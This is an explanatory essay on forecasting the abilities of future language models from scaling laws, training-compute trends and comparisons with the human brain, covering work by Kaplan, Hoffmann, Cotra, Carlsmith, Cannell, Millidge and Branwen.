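# Forecasting the abilities of the next language models from the human brain and from scaling trends

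## What is being forecast, and the quantities used

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Forecasting its abilities means saying, before it is trained, which tasks it will be able to do. Forecasters have relied mostly on comparisons with the human brain and on trends relating the resources used in training to the trained model's performance.

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. After reading a few examples in its input, it could translate, add three-digit numbers and use an invented word in a sentence, without further training on these tasks. People then asked what a model with 1,000 times the training compute could do. In his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen expected further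 growth of 100 to 1,000 times and wondered how anyone could predict what would emerge at which point. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the summary of an expert workshop, records that several participants expected much larger models to get still better at learning new skills from a few examples. That forecast gives a direction of change but doesn't specify a task or an amount of compute.

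### Training and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. This is repeated for billions of tokens. The network learns the rules of addition or French, to the extent that it does, because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in.

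Loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the error is −ln p, measured in nats. The error is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 2.3 nats for one tenth.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more operations. The total is therefore roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Brown and colleagues calculated 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens.

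### Two formulas for loss

A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth curves:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss. Each formula holds when the other resources are plentiful, and the one for compute holds only if the developer has also chosen the best model size for the budget. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants (8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP). They depend on how one splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more. They are small, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95.

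Our forecaster of 2020 can use the third formula to estimate the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute, which multiplies the loss by 1,000^−0.05, or 0.71. From GPT-3's budget, that takes the loss from about 1.76 nats to 1.25, so the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from 17 to 29 per cent. The forecaster had reason to trust the curve, since Brown and colleagues found that it had held, with small deviations, over two further orders of magnitude. But Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own equations contradict one another at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected the laws to fail there or earlier. GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the thousandfold forecast lies far beyond that point.

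Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a different form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

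For a given compute budget, this loss is lowest when parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for a tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. Hoffmann's team tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 across a wide range of tasks.

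The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter; GPT-3 had fewer than two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but that developers who want a model that is cheap to run deliberately train a small one for much longer. So a successor model's parameter count is by itself a poor guide to how good it will be, which is a problem for anyone comparing that count with the size of a brain.

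The form of the scaling law was settled before its constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fit described it poorly, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the published values were rounded. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366) imply about 20, which is consistent with that ratio.

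With these constants, our forecaster can make a second prediction. The predicted loss for GPT-3 is 2.01 nats. A model with 1,000 times the compute, split at 20 tokens per parameter, would have about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens, and a loss of 1.87. These levels cannot be compared with those from the Kaplan formula, since the two teams used different text, but the predicted fall is much smaller, at 7 per cent against 29 per cent. The 7 per cent fall is small relative to the total loss, but most of the remaining loss is the floor E, and the part above the floor shrinks by nearly three quarters. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that distance from such a floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small step towards it could markedly improve quality.

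Both formulas predict loss, and neither contains a term for arithmetic, programming or any other downstream ability, meaning performance on a task other than next-token prediction. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in capability, much as one cannot tell from an economy's steady growth which particular inventions are behind it. A forecaster therefore needs a further premise to get from loss to abilities, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

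### Training compute from GPT-2 onward

OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for anyone to calculate its training compute, but outsiders have had to estimate the figure for most later models. The research organisation Epoch AI bases its estimates on a model's design and training data where it can, and otherwise on the hardware and the length of the training run.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
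|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10²¹ | rough guess from its size |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | developer's calculation |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | no figure found; more than GPT-5 | outside comparison |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | no figure found; less than GPT-4.5 | outside comparison |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | outside estimate, the largest found |
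| Closed frontier models of 2026 | 2026 | no estimate found | |

The guess for GPT-2's training compute is based on a smaller version of GPT-3, which had 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion and took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. The guess is fair only if the two models trained on similar amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a lower bound for GPT-4, which it lists as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

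Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it calls xAI's Grok 4 the largest known training run. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. The model our forecaster had to imagine now exists, so we can check such forecasts against what happened.

"Training compute" in the table covers only the final training run. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, though developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute overall. Because a later model may use less training compute than its predecessor, a forecast for a given amount of compute may have no obvious model to check it against. Some of the compute estimates, such as Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3 Opus, are derived from the model's benchmark scores, so they cannot be used as evidence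 that compute predicts benchmark scores.

### The brain's quantities

For the brain, the firm numbers are the counts of cells.

| Quantity | Usual figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | about 86 billion | measured, in a few brains |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | about 16 billion | measured, in a few brains |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | inferred from small samples of tissue |
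| Average firing rate | 0.1 to a few spikes per second | inferred; single cells measured |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | inferred, with strong assumptions |
| Words heard by age 18 | about 100 million | extrapolated from early childhood |

Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, are usually treated as the counterpart of parameters because each has a strength that experience can change. Nobody has counted them all, so the usual estimate multiplies the number of neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The upper end may well be too high, because some 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells have only a handful of synapses. Even at the lower end, the brain has about 500 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

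The figure for operations per second is less well supported. One common calculation multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second. It then multiplies this by the number of operations a computer is assumed to need to imitate one event, between 1 and 100. That last range comes from a judgement about which details of a synapse matter for thought, rather than from any measurement of the brain. The same uncertainty applies to any brain anchor, which is an estimate from biology of the compute or size at which a machine should match a person.

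The last row of the table starts from an estimate that a young American child hears around 6 million words a year, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) takes from a 1995 study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley. At that rate, the child would hear 108 million words by age 18. Reading adds to this, but even someone who read 250 words a minute through every waking hour from birth would read only about 1.6 billion words by the same age. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens correspond to more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times what the child hears by 18. Brown and colleagues listed the amount of text GPT-3 needed among its limitations. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, which GPT-3 did not have.

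### Three senses of "qualitatively new"

People who say that a larger model will do something qualitatively new can mean quite different things by it.

A forecast of a new ability may mean that a test score will rise above chance. On ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored between 34 and 40 per cent, while guessing among the three answers gives 33. A successor that scored 80 per cent would have an ability that GPT-3 barely showed. Researchers call such an ability emergent if it could not be predicted from smaller models' scores. This sense of a new ability is the easiest to check, though the result depends on the choice of test and scoring rule.

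They may mean a kind of task that no earlier model could do. Branwen called GPT-3's gains over GPT-2 "qualitatively distinct" because GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input. But GPT-2 already had some ability to do tasks without task-specific training. It answered 4 per cent of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and GPT-3 answered 30 per cent correctly when given examples. Whether this is a new kind of task or a better score on an old one depends on what score counts as being able to do the task, so a forecaster who doesn't choose that score in advance can claim success whatever happens.

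Or they may mean a new kind of cognition, such as real reasoning instead of recall. Scores alone do not establish this, because it is a claim about the process inside the model. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned tasks afresh from the examples in its input or recognised them from training, and suspected that this varied by task. Much of the argument between believers and sceptics is about cognition in this sense, but most of the evidence is about scores.

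People have seriously defended four answers to the question of 2020. The first is that human-like abilities arrive when a model's size or compute roughly matches the brain's. The second is that larger networks with more data keep acquiring new abilities, and the brain is at most an example of what scale can do. The third is that certain abilities will stay out of reach until designers add mechanisms that the brain has and language models lack, such as lasting memory. The fourth is that neither the brain nor a trend in loss gives good grounds for predicting which new abilities the next model will have.

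## The view that ability follows when models match the brain in size

The human brain proves that a certain amount of computation is enough for human thought. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, and evolved by natural selection without a plan. Reasoning and speech happen within the limits of the brain's cells and their connections, so an estimate of what those cells can compute is also an estimate of how much computation is enough for thought. People who hold this view expect models to approach human abilities at about the size of a human brain, and to show lesser abilities at the size of smaller brains.

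The small size of the human genome suggests that the right arrangement for a large network may be simple enough for engineers to find. Daniel Dewey pointed out in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) that the genome holds about 750 megabytes, which is very unlikely to be enough to set each of 10¹⁴ synapses individually. Most of the detail in an adult brain must then come from development and learning, so evolution had to find a fairly compact recipe for something that learns. Training a large network on a great deal of data looks like a process of the same kind. If so, machines may have been held back more by their small size than by the lack of some special design.

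### From one number to a range

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view its modern form. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing, and projected human-level machines around 2028. He explained the estimate again in a 1998 article. Robot-vision programs needed about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the human retina, and the brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain should need about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected a computer of that speed to cost around $1,000 some time in the 2020s. A great strength of the calculation is that it starts from nervous tissue whose job engineers had actually matched, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does a similar amount of work for its size.

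Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the neuroscience for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He gave the range listed earlier among the brain's quantities, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec's estimate lies near the bottom of this range, which is much less precise but better founded, because it draws on two decades of further work.

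Dewey used Carlsmith's range to derive an upper bound on the network size that anyone should need. He assumed that a network performs about 10 FLOP per parameter per input, so one that does a brain-second of computation per input has between 10¹² and 10¹⁶ parameters. He also assumed, though he thought it highly unlikely, that the brain is fully optimised for every task it performs. Developers stop training networks well before they are fully optimised, and the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implies that a network trained this way must be about twice as large to reach the same loss. So 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters should suffice for anything a person can do within a second, and longer thoughts can be chains of one-second steps. Much smaller networks had already matched people at classifying images and choosing good moves in Go, as one would expect if this range is an upper bound.

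The ceiling for a successor to GPT-3 is between 11 and more than 100,000 times GPT-3's parameter count. A forecaster who accepted every step of the argument could therefore expect human-level one-second abilities in the next model, or only after five tenfold increases in size.

### Cotra's six anchors

Dewey drew heavily on a much longer study, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which uses the comparison to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. By this, Cotra meant a model that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Epoch AI, which published a visual guide to the study, describes her method as treating compute as a key bottleneck. She first estimated how much training compute, in FLOP, such a model would take with the methods of 2020, and then when that much compute would be affordable.

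Her central estimate of the brain's computation is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a network of 2020 design would need ten times as much to do the same work, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", a second of thinking at human pace. To convert this into a parameter count, she noted that ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass, and that between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second should match human speech, reading and reaction times. Allowing for both ranges, she settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

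The cost of training such a network follows from one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training samples the network needs, which grows with its size; K and α are constants estimated from experiments on existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, the time a learner must think or act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A language model gets feedback at the next token, while the founder of a company may wait years. Each sample requires computation over a whole horizon, so a horizon 1,000 times as long requires 1,000 times as much training computation.

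Cotra gives the example of a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She guessed that it would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and that each lesson would last an hour. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the number of lessons is 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰. Training then takes 10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or about 2 × 10²⁵. At the 2020 price of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this would cost about $200 million, and Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a program that learns games. GPT-3 already had nearly 60 times as many parameters as this example requires, but on her account it lacked training on hour-long lessons.

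### Why horizon length matters so much

Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She found every value from one second to several years plausible.

The case for a long horizon starts with how much more experience neural networks need than people do. GPT-3 trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, and OpenAI's program for the game Dota trained on 7,000 years of play, while professional players need a few years. A model that could replace a scientist or take on an arbitrary job would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Cotra doubted that researchers would write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, so training would have to discover one, a process called meta-learning. In animals, natural selection discovered such algorithms by acting on brains over whole lifetimes, and the relevant generations lasted months or years.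 Perhaps it takes that long to tell which of two similar learners is better.

Training with quick feedback may still prepare models for long tasks. People can immediately reward a model for behaviour that they know will help later, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A developer might train a model on single steps of reasoning and have it combine them to solve long problems. Some skills learned on small problems, such as the rules of addition, may also carry over to large ones. Cotra thought that models with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 per cent of the economically valuable work that people do, with customer service, research assistance and routine coding among the candidates. This is the closest her study comes to a forecast about the next few language models, and it is based on how the work divides into short pieces with clear feedback,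 with little reliance on the brain.

Real training would mix horizons, and one of her illustrations shows how much the average depends on the mix. In it, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to skills with the next longest horizon, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent.

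### The anchors, their weights and the date

Cotra did not choose one horizon or one biological comparison. She worked out six and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, with an allowance for cruder methods | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
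| Genome | Network as fast as the brain but with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, lessons lasting years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
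| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the most direct comparison. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in all. Training GPT-3 took nearly a third of that, so the raw figure implied that its immediate successor would reach human-level learning. Cotra did not believe this, and raised her median to 10²⁷ FLOP to allow for the relative crudeness of artificial designs and learning methods. She then gave less probability to very low figures, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

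She was sceptical of the genome anchor too. If the number of lessons depended on the 750 million bytes of a genome rather than on the size of the brain it builds, the game-learning model would cost only a few million dollars. Yet researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex new skills quickly. The anchor also requires a network that performs millions of operations per parameter at each step, whereas existing networks performed between 1 and 100.

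The largest estimate is based on evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed this anchor in 2023 and lowered the figure to an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, but they had doubts about the whole exercise. Some of the quantities in it vary by many orders of magnitude, and they found the step from an amount of computation to an amount of intelligence abstract and strange.

If each anchor is treated as a single point and the weights are added in order of increasing compute, the total passes one half at the medium-horizon network, which needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 10¹¹ times the compute of GPT-3. The three neural-network anchors start from the same brain and the same network but span seven orders of magnitude, almost entirely because their horizon lengths differ. Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute spans four. Horizon length, a judgement about how machines learn, is therefore the largest term in the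 forecast.

At 2020 prices, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost some 3,000 times the world's annual output, so the forecast depends on how fast compute becomes affordable. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out how Cotra predicts this by multiplying together changes in hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. A developer could close a 10¹¹-fold gap with a budget of $100 billion (about 30,000 times the price of GPT-3's compute), hardware 1,000 times cheaper, and algorithms that need one three-thousandth of the compute. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed the compute requirement would halve every two years, up to a total improvement of about five orders of magnitude, so its median falls to 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100. The long-horizon median falls from 10³⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP over the same period.

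Dewey made a rougher estimate that included no algorithmic progress. He assumed budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion and prices of 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, and concluded that the largest training runs of the next 20 to 50 years might use between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome medians fall inside that range, and the medium-horizon median lies just above it.

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) restates the result of the whole calculation as a probability of roughly 15 per cent for transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Strictly, these are dates at which someone could train such a model. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adds a guess of up to four years for engineering, training and economic effect.

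### A bound in place of a date

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called this the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. He was forecasting AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that people had raised with him, but still found the method useful for setting bounds on when such AI might arrive.

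Setting a latest date for human-level intelligence requires much less from the anchors than predicting when it will arrive. If a training run the size of evolution would be enough to produce it, the year in which somebody can afford such a run is a latest date. This holds whether the right horizon is a minute or a year, because a better method would only bring the date forward. The objection that no one will build AI by repeating evolution doesn't refute this argument, which uses evolution only as the expensive method that is known to work.

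The evolution anchor is not a firm upper bound. It counts the computation in animals' nervous systems, but a developer who wanted to repeat the process would also have to simulate the world in which the animals lived. Cotra expected environments to need much less computation than the agents in them. This is plausible for text and simple games, but much less so for an ecosystem with weather, prey and rivals. She also gave a 10 per cent probability to "none of these is enough", thereby allowing that the upper bound may be too low. There is no firm lower bound either, since a more efficient learner than the brain may be possible.

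Karnofsky reads the method as giving a latest date for human-level intelligence. Most objections to the method's details do not undermine this reading, but it is of little use for forecasting successor models because it does not indicate which abilities will come before that date, in what order, or whether the next model will have any of them.

### Cannell's product of computation and time

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, tried in 2022 to fill in the stages on the way. He proposed that the ability of a brain or a network tracks a single product:

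P = C × T

C is the number of operations per step and T the number of steps in a lifetime or a training run. For a network, P is simply its training compute. For an animal, it is all the computation that the brain performs while it learns. There are no horizons and no weights. Cannell picked 17 brains, parts of brains and artificial networks, more or less at random from the well-known ones, and set them out in order of P. A selection shows the idea:

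| System | P (operations) | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee's brain | 10¹⁷ | general behaviour of a bee |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | classifies images |
| Cat's brain | 2 × 10²¹ | ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven's brain | 2 × 10²² | uses tools, plans |
| VPT (2022) | 5 × 10²² | plays Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | many language tasks |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | many language tasks |
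| Human "linguistic cortex" | 10²⁴ | human language |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ | general intelligence |

The human total corresponds to 10¹⁶ operations a second for a billion seconds. It is ten times Cotra's raw lifetime figure because it implies a brain ten times as fast. Both speeds lie within Carlsmith's range, so neuroscience gives no basis for choosing between them.

On this scale, GPT-3 is at a thirtieth of the whole brain but nearly a third of the linguistic cortex, and Cannell thought the second comparison was the right one. A language model has no body to control and no visual signals to interpret, so it should be compared with the part of the brain that handles language. He listed long-term memory, coherence and general reasoning among the abilities that language models still lacked in 2022, and noted that in people these depend on other regions, such as the hippocampus and the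 prefrontal cortex. The comparison by region therefore explains the models' strengths and gaps better than a comparison with the whole brain does. It also implies that fluent, human-level language should take about a tenth of the compute that general intelligence does.

Cannell used the trend in training compute to estimate that machines would match honey bees between 2012 and 2016, ravens between 2016 and 2024, and people between 2026 and 2032. He expected human-level language or vision around 2024, give or take three years, and put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at about 75 per cent. He did not see hardware as an obstacle, because 10²⁵ operations would in principle take under 1,000 chip-years on a new Nvidia chip and cost tens of millions of dollars. He allowed that human-level AI might take new algorithms as well as scale, but thought ideas were easy to come by compared with the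 compute needed to test them.

The table fits well, but it is hard to see what could have made it fit badly. Cannell wrote that most of his artificial systems are specialists in separate fields, which makes direct comparison of their performance mostly meaningless. He matched machines with animals by impression, guessing that most people would rank an Atari-playing program near a honey bee or a lizard, and VPT near a cat. Someone who thinks a bee is far cleverer than an Atari program can move the bee up the list, and the only consequence is a weaker correlation. Large-brained animals such as elephants and pilot whales are hard to explain with any rule of this kind, and Cannell had to bring in their cortical neurons, upbringing and surroundings to account for them.

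One row of Cannell's table shows that the rule depends heavily on its conditions. The computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum had performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, some 5,000 times the human total, and had learned nothing. Cannell answers that P predicts ability only for a flexible, efficient design whose memory and data grow in proportion to each other. That is reasonable, but people disagree about whether a given network meets the condition. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice Cannell's figure for a human life. Anyone who judges that it fell short of general intelligence can keep the rule by saying that GPT-4's design was not efficient enough, but then the rule did not predict what GPT-4 would do.

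### Millidge's count of language neurons

Beren Millidge, a researcher who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, also compared language models with a part of the brain in 2022, but he considered size and not time. He multiplied the cortex's 16 billion neurons by the low estimate of 1,000 synapses each to get 16 trillion synapses, and he treated each synapse as roughly equal to one parameter. Broca's area and Wernicke's area, two regions well known for their part in language, make up about 3 of the roughly 50 areas into which anatomists divide the cortex, or 6 per cent.

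From this Millidge estimated that 400 to 700 million neurons deal with language, equivalent to some 400 to 700 billion parameters. Six per cent of 16 billion is actually 960 million, so his range implies a share of 2.5 to 4.4 per cent; he did remark that 6 per cent seemed a little high. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of the day, had 540 billion parameters. Millidge concluded that language models were already at about the human level in language, to within an order of magnitude or so, and he thought their performance supported this. They were much better than people at some language tasks and much worse at others, such as abstract logic and staying consistent over a long text, which probably draw on other parts of the brain.

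He then applied the same method to vision and hearing, where model size no longer matched ability. About 30 per cent of the cortex serves vision, which he estimated to be equivalent to 3 to 5 trillion parameters. The image generator Stable Diffusion had about 900 million, and the best image classifiers had around 100 million. By these figures, machine vision should have been three or four orders of magnitude short of human vision, but to Millidge it looked much closer. For hearing, he expected 700 billion to a trillion parameters, but the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, came near human accuracy in transcription with 1.55 billion.

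Millidge saw two possible explanations, both of which weaken the forecast from size. Artificial networks may be far more efficient than the brain at these tasks, perhaps by hundreds or thousands of times, in which case human-level ability may come long before the sizes match. Or the brain may be solving a much harder problem, such as interpreting and imagining moving scenes, of which labelling a photograph is a small part. A match in size would then be weak evidence of how a model will do on any particular test. Since only one of the three attempts produced a match, the match for language may be a coincidence.

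Millidge's estimate is also less secure than it looks, because Cannell tried to measure the same faculty in the same year and got a result about ten times larger. In Cannell's table, the linguistic cortex can store about 10¹⁴ bits and GPT-3 about 3 × 10¹², a ratio of more than 30. Millidge's language areas have only two to four times as many parameters as GPT-3. Much of the difference comes from where each of them draws the boundary of the brain's language areas. Millidge said that he would be surprised to be wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude, a margin that covers the difference in size between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

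### A tenth of a brain

The comparison with the whole brain came up again in March 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, when a reader replied to Thane Ruthenis's pessimistic forecast, *A Bear Case: My Predictions Regarding AI Progress*. Ruthenis argued that language models were becoming more pleasant without becoming much more capable. The programmer Simon Willison quoted from the forecast on 10 March (Willison 2025).

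This reader shared much of the pessimism but offered an optimistic explanation of the same facts. GPT-4.5 was still small compared with a human brain, like a long-lived parrot that had heard the whole internet, so it was unsurprising that it generalised worse than people do. The reader thought the poor generalisation was due to the model's size, and that an increase of one to four orders of magnitude might fix it.

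Another participant asked whether GPT-4.5 was really so small. If it had something like 10 trillion parameters and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, it was a tenth the size of a brain. The first reader replied that a tenth was within the range they had in mind, and that a person born with 10 per cent or less of the normal amount of brain tissue might well have a learning disability that affected the kinds of generalisation they could make. The reader also conceded that comparing parameter counts with brain sizes is somewhat fraught.

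The analogy implies a prediction that most brain comparisons avoid, that larger successors will be visibly better at applying what they have learned to new cases. But the model's size is uncertain. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, and the participant who supplied the figure of 10 trillion put a question mark in front of it. The human case also differs. Someone born with a tenth of a brain must use it to breathe, see, walk and talk, with only an ordinary childhood's experience to learn from, whereas GPT-4.5 used all its parameters for text and was trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of years.

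One commenter in the exchange estimated what a full-sized artificial brain would require. The commenter assumed 250 trillion parameters, the middle of an estimate of 200 to 300 trillion synapses, and a sparse design in which only one parameter in 32 is active for any token. Such a network has about 8 trillion active parameters. At 350 training tokens per active parameter, it needs 2,700 trillion tokens and about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, on a $300 billion computing system built with 2029 hardware. Natural text falls far short of that amount, even if it is reused many times. Yet people, including those blind from birth, become intelligent on a tiny fraction of it, so the commenter inferred that the brain can generate a lot of training material from a little. Someone else replied that evolution had already done much of the training. Under either explanation, a network with as many parameters as the brain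 has synapses would still lack something the brain has, and a forecaster could not tell from the next model's size whether its developers had found it.

The choice of comparison matters even more than the guess about GPT-4.5's size. With ten trillion parameters, GPT-4.5 would have a tenth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, but 14 to 25 times what Millidge allotted to the language areas. If the whole brain is the right comparison, GPT-4.5 should have been severely limited, with its best abilities still to come. If the language areas are, it should long since have surpassed human speakers at everything those areas do, and a larger successor would gain little more from size.

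## The view that scale alone brings new abilities

Without estimating the size of a brain, some forecasters expect larger models to gain new abilities. They argue that a network which keeps getting better at predicting text must eventually learn whatever the text depends on, including facts about the world and reasoning. Branwen makes this case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. According to what Branwen calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a design that keeps improving as it grows, they can simply train ever larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well at everything the data contains.

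### The argument from prediction

The argument runs as follows:

1. Loss keeps falling as developers increase a network's size, data and compute.
2. After a network has learned spelling, grammar and common associations, only knowledge of the world and reasoning can remove the errors that remain.
3. A network with a low enough loss must therefore have that knowledge and be able to reason.

The scaling laws are the evidence for falling loss. Several earlier models had led Branwen to suspect that the curves were starting to bend, and that growth beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, but GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and showed no bend.

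To explain which errors remain, he follows a network through its training and gives its loss in bits per character. One bit, or 0.69 nats, is the loss from predicting a fair coin toss. The figures are only illustrative, and he bases them on watching small networks that read text one letter at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing; it guesses at random |
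| about 5 | how often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | which words exist, plurals, punctuation |
| under 3 | which words go together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | how to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | what a person can predict |

Progress near the bottom of the table takes a lot of compute and barely changes the average. Branwen gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader notices the wrong pronoun, but correcting it adds only one letter. A network that gives "he" and "she" equal probability does one bit worse on this sentence than a network that always chooses correctly, which is a difference of 0.014 bits per character over 73 characters.

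Other mistakes add even less to a network's prediction error. A network may write that someone is alive and, ten sentences later, treat the same person as dead. To avoid this, it has to keep track of the person through the whole story, but doing so improves its predictions by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. The same is true of knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, or following a dozen dinner guests as they scheme against one another. Branwen puts the gap between a good network and a person at a little over 0.4 bits, and that gap must include everything the person understands and the network doesn't. He asks how anyone could say that a network failed to understand if it could predict any text, including a mathematics lesson or an exam, as well as a person.

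He compares these last fractions of a bit to the rare decisions in a human life. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, and people differ mostly in how they handle unusual choices. One bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, so a small improvement in the average may matter a great deal if it comes from better handling of those rare decisions.

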